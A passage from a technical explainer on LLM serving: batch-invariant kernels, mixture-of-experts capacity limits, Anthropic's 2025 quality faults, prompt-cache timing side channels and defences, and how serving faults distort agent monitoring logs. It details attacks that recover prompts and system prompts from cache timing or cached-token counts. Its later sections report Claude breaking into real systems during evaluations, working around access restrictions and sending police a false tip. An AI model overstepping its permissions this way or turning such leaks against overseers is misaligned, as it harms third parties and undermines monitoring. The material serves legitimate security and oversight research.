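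Later tests found larger slowdowns. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubles the delay. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that SGLang's mode raised the delay per token to 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard figure, and vLLM's raised it to 2.8 to 10.3 times. The highest multiples reflect server overload more than the arithmetic, because they come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slowed server could handle them and its queue kept growing.

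One user's request for a reproducible answer can also slow down other users' requests in the same batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text normally, then rechecks the tokens in a fixed-size computation, but only for requests that need determinism. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

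Other researchers keep the size of the batch constant. Many kernels give a request the same result in any position as long as the total size stays the same, a weaker property that *CoRun* (2026) calls position invariance. A server can therefore fill up a small batch with dummy requests and keep using its fast kernels. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5% to 7%. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, lets the batch size vary but fixes the few settings through which it affects the choice of kernel. When they tuned Detent for the traffic, its delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard delay. With settings tuned for different traffic, it could take up to four times as long as with the right ones.

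DeepSeek, a large Chinese developer, has already built batch invariance into its own software. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure for it. Part of the motive is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, can become unstable if the training software calculates different probabilities than the server does. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) made the two agree in one such training run, with a 25% overhead.

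Most operators of open-source servers still have to turn on batch invariance themselves. In vLLM it is off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature. SGLang's operators also have to turn on its deterministic mode, although SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes a mixture-of-experts model, a type the first version did not support. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of addition. Two batch-invariant servers that use different numbers of GPUs can therefore give different outputs for the same request.

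Customers of a hosted service usually can't choose any of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero and that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, which makes it harder to check a log by rerunning the prompt.

### When the contents of other requests matter

The effects described so far depend only on the size and shape of the batch. Some methods of saving memory or time also make one user's output depend on what the other requests contain.

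One such method stores intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16. To make them fit, the server divides them by a scale, which it may set from the largest value present. If it uses a single scale for the whole batch, an unusually large value in Ben's request makes the rounding coarser in Ana's. Xin and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to batch invariance and recommend a separate scale for each token or one fixed in advance. This effect may have contributed to a result in *The Replay Gap* (2026), where repeated runs of an agent on an 8-bit model diverged in 90% to 96% of cases at temperature zero. Repeated runs on a larger model with a different kind of compression stayed close to the original run. The two models differed in more than their number format, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

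An output can depend more strongly on the other requests in its batch in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. Some of their layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 per token. The router's choice normally depends only on the token and its context. But popular experts can become overloaded while others wait. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that the busiest expert could receive more than seven times the average load.

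A server can prevent this by limiting how many tokens each expert accepts. For a batch of *t* tokens, with *n* experts and *k* experts per token, the limit is

capacity = γ × *t* × *k* / *n*,

where γ, the capacity factor, sets how far above the average load an expert may go. Suppose a batch has 64 tokens and the model sends each to 2 of its 8 experts. The average load is 16 tokens, and a capacity factor of 1.5 raises the limit to 24. If 30 tokens are sent to the same expert, 6 of them have to do without it. While the model is generating answers, each request usually contributes one token to the batch, so Ana's token competes almost entirely with other people's.

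*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a model that limits how many tokens each expert can process is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single input. Batch-invariant kernels cannot fix this, because even with perfect arithmetic, the same input could produce a different result when batched with different requests. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) is one of a few studies of whether someone could exploit this dependence.

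How much the limit lowers benchmark scores depends on which tokens the experts reject. He et al. measured an average score of 64.0 on eight benchmarks without a limit. With a capacity factor of 1.5, the average fell to 55.1 when each expert rejected the tokens that came last in the batch, but only to 63.1 when it rejected those with the lowest router scores. Under the router-score rule, the order of tokens in the batch doesn't affect the output, but which other tokens are in the batch still does. He et al. add that existing models often run without a limit when they answer users, so this effect may be absent from many current services.

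Newer methods make tokens share experts on purpose. A batch of 16 tokens would use about 82 of Qwen3-30B's 128 experts if the choices were evenly spread, and loading each one from memory takes time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its top few experts and fills the remaining places with experts that the server is already loading for other tokens. This cut the delay in the expert layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for the larger Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

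The accuracy depends on having other tokens in the batch to borrow experts from. With three guaranteed experts, Qwen3-30B scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 when tokens could borrow and 51.2% when they could not, compared with 80.4% for the unmodified model. A request running alone would have no other requests to borrow from and could get a much worse answer than on a busy server, unless the operator turned the method off for small batches. *BASE* (2026) goes further by fixing the number of experts the server may load for the whole batch, then choosing the set based on how much leaving out the others would change the result.

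### Three faults at Anthropic

All the effects above follow from the software's design. Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September 2025 instead describes three faults, which lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September. One of the faults depended on batch size, and none of them sent one user's text to another.

| Fault | Models | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September |
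| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Most likely token lost | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| | Opus 3 (probable) | Until 12 September |
| | Sonnet 4 (possible) | Not established |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem does not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

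About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate per request can affect many users, because a coding agent sends so many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected. The actual chances were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", which means that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had repeated problems after one message was misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

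Customers who used Claude through other companies were less affected. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic had fixed its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock when it published the postmortem.

The corrupted tokens came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The fault put foreign characters in English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

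The third fault had a longer history and involved how Claude chooses the next token. Claude normally samples from a shortlist of the most probable tokens, whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%. Because the model is spread over many chips, finding this shortlist means sorting probabilities across all of them. To do this faster, Anthropic used a method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make errors only among the least likely tokens.

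In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. Its engineers later traced the problem to a precision mismatch. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

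The faulty shortlist affected answers far more seriously than rounding, because it could leave out a token that the model strongly preferred. Rounding can only decide between tokens that were almost tied, so either choice was reasonable. If the model gave "Paris" a 98% probability as the capital of France, a rounding error would not change the answer, but a shortlist without "Paris" would force a wrong one.

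Anthropic states in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That may well be its policy, but batch size depends on load, so this fault could make quality vary with demand without anyone intending it.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent. By then the faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

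Anthropic's pre-release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of servers. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if a bad token breaks a line of code, the model may fix the line and still pass the benchmark. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a small decline.

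Privacy controls slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. The top-k fault was hard to reproduce even with a suitable prompt. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

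Anthropic revised its public account of the incident as it learned more. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved faults on 9 September and said that the one that began on 5 August had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem then described three faults and gave the peak of 16%. A customer who read only the first notice would have underestimated how many requests were affected on 31 August.

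Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k method with an exact one, which it found no longer carried a heavy performance penalty, and moved some related calculations to 32-bit numbers. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, committed to running them continuously on production servers, and planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Continuous testing should catch a routing error like the one in August, because test requests go through the same load balancer as customers' requests. It is less certain to catch a fault like the top-k one, because test requests would have to land in batches of the sizes that trigger it.

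## What response times reveal about cached prompts

A server that finds the start of a prompt in its cache can skip that part of the prefill, so the answer begins sooner. This can cut the time to first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. If strangers share the cache, a fast answer to a prompt the user has never sent suggests that somebody else recently sent one with the same beginning. Security researchers call this a timing side channel, because the information comes from the response time rather than the text.

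Suppose a law firm uses an AI service to review a confidential draft contract, and a competitor has obtained a copy. If the competitor sends the same draft and the answer starts unusually fast, someone on the service has probably been working on that document. The competitor doesn't learn who, or any text that wasn't in the copy. Recovering text the competitor doesn't have is much harder, because timing can only confirm a correct guess. Researchers disagree mainly about how much harder it is.

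### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 companies in September and early October 2024 to find out which cached prompts and who shared the caches. A single fast response proves little because network delays and server load vary, so the researchers collected two sets of response times from each service, one for prompts whose beginnings they had already sent and one for entirely new prompts. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, was that both sets follow the same distribution, as they should if the service does not cache.

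To compare the sets, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *t* of [F₁(*t*) − F₂(*t*)],

where F₁(*t*) is the share of responses in the first set that had begun by time *t*, and F₂(*t*) is the same share for the new prompts. If 70% of the first set had begun within 0.3 seconds but only 20% of the second, *D* would be at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, the chance of a gap of at least *D* is roughly e^(−250*D*²), so *D* had to reach about 0.27, or slightly more where they ran several tests on one service. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, which ruled out an accidental match with a stranger's text.

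The comparison covered three levels of sharing: within a single account, between two users in the same organisation, and between customers with no connection to each other. Caching at the third level is called global sharing, and it means any customer's prompt can speed up the answer to any other customer's.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers and global sharing at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared caches only within an organisation. At OpenAI and Azure, the global sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. This matters because businesses often send their internal documents to such models. OpenAI's chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared caches only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said.

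Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model is decoder-only, which the company had not disclosed. A decoder-only model processes each token without looking ahead. Only with such a model can a server reuse its work on the beginning of a text when the ending changes.

Finding no timing difference was weaker evidence than finding one. DeepSeek cached prompts and reported cache hits in its responses, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. Some of the other providers where they detected no caching may also have had caches.

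The researchers notified the eight companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results came out. The most demanding tests of the chat services cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each, so outsiders can afford to check a provider's promises about isolation.

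### Who shares a cache in 2026

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, list who can share a cache on some of the main services:

| Service | Requests that can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same organisation |
| Anthropic | Same workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Same account |
| Google Vertex AI | Same project |
| vLLM | All on the same server, unless the operator separates them |

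None of the commercial services in the table shares caches between unrelated customers. However, the table includes only two of the seven providers where Gu and colleagues found global sharing, so it doesn't show what the five smaller ones do now.

These boundaries separate the provider's direct customers, who may have customers of their own. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, which are gateways that resell access to many models. A relay gives each customer a separate key but often forwards all their requests under one key of its own. The provider then treats the relay's customers as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

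Sun and colleagues examined five open-source gateways and found that none tied customers to separate provider keys by default. When two customers shared a provider key, one could benefit from the other's cached prompts on all five gateways, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. Adding more keys does not necessarily help, because three of the gateways choose a key separately for each request, so over time each customer's prompts end up in the caches of all the keys.

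They also tested 28 closed models that were among the most popular on OpenRouter in one week of summer 2026. They found cache sharing between accounts for 12 models, which made up 33.7% of the 28 models' token volume. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and results for the other 15 were inconclusive or missing, so the true number could be higher. In a separate comparison on one route, accounts shared a cache in all five trials with OpenRouter's keys and in none of the five with customers' own keys.

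Sun and colleagues used the count of cached tokens that providers include in their responses, so they did not need to measure response times. Network delays don't affect this count. It lets customers check their bills, but on a pooled key it also reveals other customers' cache hits.

### From confirming a text to recovering one

Two laboratory studies showed that an outsider could recover a prompt almost word for word under favourable conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, tested SGLang on their own server with a 13-billion-parameter model. They relied on the order in which the server handled requests rather than the delay itself. By default, SGLang gave priority to waiting requests whose beginnings matched the most cached text, so the order revealed which requests matched.

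They succeeded 99% of the time when they knew a prompt's template and wanted only the details a user had filled in, 98% when they knew the details and wanted the template, and 95% when they knew neither. These rates include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, they recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely, or 81%. In one case, they knew the template of a prompt asking for a diet plan and needed only 60 requests to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height.

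Wu and colleagues also found that results worsened with more than 200 simulated users, because new requests pushed the target out of the cache. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent fewer than one request per second. A commercial server could be much busier, though it might also have more room for cached text. Unusual words were also harder to recover. The word fragment "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where a request may go to a different machine from the one that holds the cached text.

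*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured the delay directly and focused on system prompts, the standing instructions a business places before its users' messages. The researchers could tell with 99% accuracy whether one more token was in the cache, and falsely reported a match in 0.3% of cases. They recovered system prompts with an average accuracy of 89.0%, using about 111 requests per token. At that rate, a 500-token system prompt would take about 56,000 requests.

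Song and colleagues also studied semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. A user who asks for "a comedy movie" may get the answer to someone else's differently worded request. The researchers distinguished cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy with one trial and 95.4% with five. An outsider can detect an earlier question without knowing its exact wording, but learns only its approximate subject.

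A cache is a risk between customers only if they share it. Gu and colleagues found that Anthropic did not share caches between organisations and DeepSeek did not share them between users. Song and colleagues also tested commercial services and concluded that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI were vulnerable because they used shared caches, which is too strong a conclusion for at least Claude and DeepSeek.

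vLLM's developers published their own measurements in May 2025. GitHub's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (2025) gives the results as AUC, the "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. An AUC of 0.5 means that timing is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that every hit is faster than every miss. With one matching token the AUC was 0.571, and with eight it was 0.99.

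Hits and misses were therefore almost perfectly separable at eight tokens, but eight unknown tokens could still be hard to find. If one correct guess is mixed in with *N* wrong ones, an average of (1 − AUC) × *N* wrong guesses will be faster than the correct one. With 1,000 wrong guesses, that average is 429 at an AUC of 0.571 and 10 at an AUC of 0.99, so even at the higher AUC a single round of timings would not pick out the right text.

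The test also used cache blocks of two tokens, while vLLM's default is 16. Since vLLM reuses only full blocks, a single matching token should save no work, which may be why the first result was close to chance. With the default setting, someone would have to guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any difference, though the difference would then be larger.

### How serious is the risk?

OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives vLLM's flaw a low official rating of 2.6 out of 10, because it is difficult to exploit and would cause a slight loss of confidentiality without affecting integrity or availability. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts from real services and failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token prevents any later token from matching, since a cache hit requires an exact match from the beginning. Repeating a measurement is also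 difficult, because sending a guess puts that guess in the cache. Gu and colleagues considered the laboratory attacks by Song and colleagues unlikely to threaten real services, noting that the tests had no network delay and relied on knowledge of what the prompts were like.

Pennas and colleagues found that response times often don't reveal whether a prompt was cached. At high load, time spent waiting in the queue hides the time saved by the cache, making hits nearly indistinguishable from misses. The difference is also smaller on faster GPUs and with short prompts, and negligible with a model of half a billion parameters. OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum for caching also makes cached text harder to infer. The company matches cached text in steps of 128 tokens, so guessing one more token correctly usually doesn't change the response time.

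These arguments apply mainly to recovering unknown text. A competitor checking whether a leaked system prompt is genuine already has the text and doesn't need to guess it. Many private details, such as an age in a medical form whose other wording is public, also have few possible values. Pennas and colleagues estimated that between 19% and 27% of prompts in three collections of chats and assistant logs contained personal information. A language model could guess the hidden details in 23% to 53% of those prompts from the surrounding text alone.

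The argument from prompt length is weaker for agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly known sets of instructions and tool descriptions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with 1,559 to 8,794 unchanging tokens, enough to meet OpenAI's minimum for caching before the user's private text began. Pennas and colleagues found that longer cached prefixes and larger models widen the gap in response time between cached and uncached prompts, and agents often have both.

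Noise in response times is no obstacle when the service reports cached tokens. In 2026, Sun and colleagues used these reports to recover eight consecutive words through one commercial relay, which Gu and colleagues had been unable to do by timing in 2024. The demonstration was modest, because Sun and colleagues had planted the words themselves and each was one of only four possibilities. Recovery also depended on stable routing, rate limits and the budget for requests. A provider could therefore remove a practical obstacle to recovery without realising that it had protected users.

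The low rating therefore seems fair for a company that buys directly from a provider that separates organisations. The risk is greater on relays that pool their customers, on vLLM servers whose operators haven't separated their tenants, and in applications where thousands of users share one business's account. In those cases, the provider's isolation works as promised but doesn't separate these customers, tenants or users from one another.

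### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to give each user or tenant a separate cache. An outsider then never gets a cache hit on anyone else's text, so they can't detect it from response times or cached-token counts. But when several users or tenants send the same text, the server must process and store it separately for each one.

In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that separating every user's cache raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that the median rose by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. On smaller models, the delay grew several-fold as load rose.

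Giving each user a separate cache loses more reuse when different users often send the same text. In one of Chu and colleagues' datasets, 63% of the cached text could be reused between users and none within a single user's requests. In another, users could reuse 31% from their own requests and 9% from other people's. The Alibaba traces described earlier, which came from real traffic, looked more like the second dataset, since nearly all cache hits came from the same user's earlier requests. Separate caches would lose few hits on such a service.

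These experiments also separated the caches of individual users, while providers such as OpenAI separate caches by organisation. A business whose thousand employees all use the same long system prompt can still cache it once for everybody. The measured slowdowns are therefore probably larger than those a provider would see from separating its customers' caches.

### A secret value in the identifier

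Separation does not require separate memory. A salt in the block identifiers has the same effect if every tenant has a different one. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, calculates each tenant's salt as

σ = HMAC(*K*, tenant),

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret key with a message and *K* is a key that only the server knows. A tenant who knows another's name still cannot calculate the other's salt.

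vLLM introduced its salt after the 2025 advisory. GitHub lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.9.0, but the salt is optional. An operator who installs the update and changes nothing else still runs a shared cache.

A customer can get a similar effect without the provider's help. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends placing a unique session identifier early in the prompt. Nobody else's prompt then matches beyond the identifier, but the customer's own sessions also can't share cached text after it, including any long instructions that every session repeats.

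Putting the salt later in the prompt preserves more of the savings from caching. Addagada estimates that adding it only where prompts begin to differ keeps 93% of those savings and leaves no timing signal between tenants. The claim about timing holds only for text after the split, because tenants still share the cache for everything before it. A confidential system prompt in the shared part would remain exposed. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the split after instructions that were already public. In their replay of 5,713 agent requests, this placement raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

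### Sharing only what seems safe

Other researchers try to restrict sharing only where it could reveal private information. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats all new cached text as private until a series of automatic checks finds nothing sensitive in it. Compared with full separation, it reduced the added delay by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. But any such system depends on recognising private information. Pennas and colleagues give the example "I work in the only bakery in the city", which identifies a person without containing a name or number.

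CacheSolidarity, which has also appeared as PrefixWall, records who first created each cached block, without analyzing what the text means. When a second user reuses a block, the system marks it. After that, users can reuse the cached blocks that follow it only if they created those blocks themselves. Suppose Ana and then Ben send prompts that begin with "Write a letter to my manager" and continue with different names. Ben's request causes the system to mark the shared beginning, so a third user who tries names after it can't get a cache hit on Ana's or Ben's.

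In tests with ten users and 1,000 requests, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text than fully separating users' caches, and cut delays by up to 30%. On average, its performance stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted cache sharing, and its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. The largest gains came from workloads that Pennas and colleagues designed so that users' prompts shared long beginnings, so a service with little overlap between prompts would gain less.

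The system marks a block only after someone else has used it, so an outsider whose first guess is correct still gets a cache hit. A secret in the first block is also exposed, because there is no earlier block to mark. In the tests, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of the prompts and SafeKV 96.95%, although Pennas and colleagues had to rebuild SafeKV from its published description. They recommend full separation for "absolute security".

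Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations users try after the same beginning. When the number becomes suspicious, it delays responses so that cache hits look like misses, while the GPU goes on to other work. This reduced three known attacks to little better than guessing and allowed up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. Mirage deliberately lets the first few attempts through, so it does little to stop someone from confirming a text they already have. It also hides only the response time, so a service that still reported the number of cached tokens, or charged less for them, would reveal the same information.

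### Private text and intact records

The text at risk includes material that overseers want to keep private. A system prompt may contain a company's safety rules for its agent, and Song and colleagues point out that someone who obtains those rules could use them to get around the restrictions. If a company has a second model review its agent's transcripts, those transcripts and the reviewer's instructions are also prompts that the serving system may cache. If both models run under one OpenAI organisation, their prompts fall within the same cache boundary. Gu and colleagues suggest separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see each other's information, and a company could separate its monitoring in the same way.

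A timing leak doesn't change what the agent does or what the log records. The agent gets the correct cached state, unlike in the faults that attached one prompt's state to another, and the outsider only observes that the state exists. However, Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's embeddings differed on apparent cache hits, by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number, and suspected that the cache stored its numbers less precisely. This is the same kind of rounding effect as in batching, and it occurs whether or not anyone measures response times.

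The victim's log is therefore still accurate, but it doesn't show that someone else has learned part of its contents. Only the provider or relay could find evidence, because it also receives the outsider's requests. Recovering an unknown text usually leaves a long series of requests that begin alike and end differently, which is the pattern Mirage counts. But confirming that a known text is in the cache can take a single request, which looks like any other customer's.

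## How serving faults become false monitoring records

Companies now learn much of what their AI agents did by searching stored transcripts, sometimes months later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six of the runs, Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

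Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The same week, it became public that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it.

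European law will also depend on such records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty does not apply yet. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys' summary of proposed amendments to the Act, lists record-keeping among the duties to be postponed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final amendments are in force and move the date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, but it does not specify how a company should show that a log entry matches what the model received and produced.

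### What each fault does to a record

Whether a log would show a serving fault depends on where the system writes it:

| Fault | Property it breaks | Client's log | Gateway's log | Engine's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response reaches the wrong request | Attribution, and completeness for the user who should have received it | Files a stranger's answer as its own | Does the same if the swap happened between gateway and provider | Has the right answer under the right request |
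| Two users' sessions or identities mix | Attribution | Looks normal to the victim | May name the wrong user | Often names no user |
| The service removes earlier reasoning or tool results from the prompt | Fidelity | Still has the removed text | Has the instruction to remove it, at most | Has the shorter prompt |
| The model works from another prompt's cached state | Fidelity | Looks normal | Has an ordinary cache hit | Reveals it only if the engine records which blocks it used and what they held |
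| The server drops the most likely token | None | Has the odd answer | Has the odd answer | Reveals the cause only if it includes token probabilities |
| The batch changes the rounding | None, but a rerun may differ | Looks normal | Looks normal | Reveals it only if the engine records the batch |
| Response times reveal cached text | None | Looks normal to the victim | May have a series of similar requests from the outsider | May have the same series |

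A misdelivered response makes two records wrong. Ana's record lacks the answer the model wrote for her, and Ben's contains an answer the model never gave him. The engine's log records both correctly, so comparing it with either client's log would reveal the swap. But the engine's log and the client's log usually belong to different companies, and neither has a reason to compare them until somebody complains.

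For an agent, the error soon enters the engine's log as well. Suppose agent 12 is tidying a report when it receives a response meant for another user's agent that contains a command to delete old test data. The client runs the command and logs the deletion under agent 12. At the next step, it sends the history back to the model, including the misdelivered response, which is labelled as the model's own words. The engine records this prompt correctly. From then on, every log shows the model ordering the deletion, and the only evidence against this is the engine's entry for the previous step. An investigator without that entry would probably conclude that the model had gone beyond its instructions, which is the kind of behaviour these reviews look for.

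Loss of fidelity causes a different problem, because investigators now experiment with transcripts as well as read them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had edited the evidence in incident transcripts and rerun its models from chosen points. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. This method relies on the transcript up to the chosen point matching what the model originally had in its prompt. If the service had silently removed some earlier reasoning, as it did for Claude Code users that April, the rerun would start from a different prompt and could give a misleading result. Nothing suggests that this happened in the incident runs.

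When Anthropic's servers dropped the most likely token in 2025, a log could have recorded the resulting text perfectly. A reader's only mistake would be to treat that text as the model's most likely answer.

### When the log itself is at fault

Records can also be wrong when the model and its connections work correctly. Many services use a tracing tool to link the events of one request, such as the model's response and the tool calls that follow, into a single timeline. The tool typically gives each request a trace ID and stores it in a variable that follows the request through the program. In an asynchronous program, this variable has to change whenever the program switches tasks.

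Code that hands work to a background thread can break the link between an event and its request. The event may then have no trace ID and drop out of the timeline. Or it may get the ID of the last request that used the thread, so the monitoring tool files it under the wrong user. Streaming adds to the risk because the last event of a response may come a minute after the request began, by which time the program has handled many others.

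GitHub's 2021 login fault included a documented case of false attribution, in which error reports contained details of unrelated requests. The same error-reporting code also leaked the cookies.

An agent's session file has a similar weakness if two copies of the agent write to it. If each copy adds its events to the end, the file keeps every event but mixes the two copies' work. This happens in Claude Code's transcripts when a user resumes one session in two terminals. If each copy instead reads the whole file, adds an event and writes everything back, one can erase the other's event. A crash halfway through a write can leave the file unreadable, which is the least harmful outcome because whoever opens it gets an error. Anthropic documents the mixing, while the other two possibilities follow from how files work.

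Microsoft's loss of customers' security logs in September 2024 shows that a fault can leave a record incomplete without interrupting any service. Customers use these logs to look for intruders in their cloud systems. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* draws on the company's preliminary review, which traced the loss to a fix made in the log collection service for another bug. The fix triggered a fault in Microsoft's monitoring agents, which are programs that upload log data, not AI agents. From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of them malfunctioned while uploading.

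The fault was reportedly a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other, so neither can continue. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and began periodically restarting the agents or their servers. This temporary remedy fits the reported cause, since a restart would clear a deadlock until the next one formed. Mitiga, a security firm, dates the workaround to 19 September and the end of the problem to 3 October.

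Microsoft called the logs "partially incomplete". A partial log may be worse for an investigator than an empty one, because the surviving entries make it look as if logging is working. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been told. A customer in that position could easily mistake the missing entries for two weeks of little activity.

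In 2025, Microsoft also fixed a flaw that had kept some file access by Copilot, its office assistant, out of the audit log.

### When the reviewer is also a model

Models do most of the transcript reading because there are too many transcripts for any team of people to read. After its July review, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent among the layers of the company's internal monitoring. *Transect* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that model judges can be wrong or misleading, and advises checking the passages behind a judgement.

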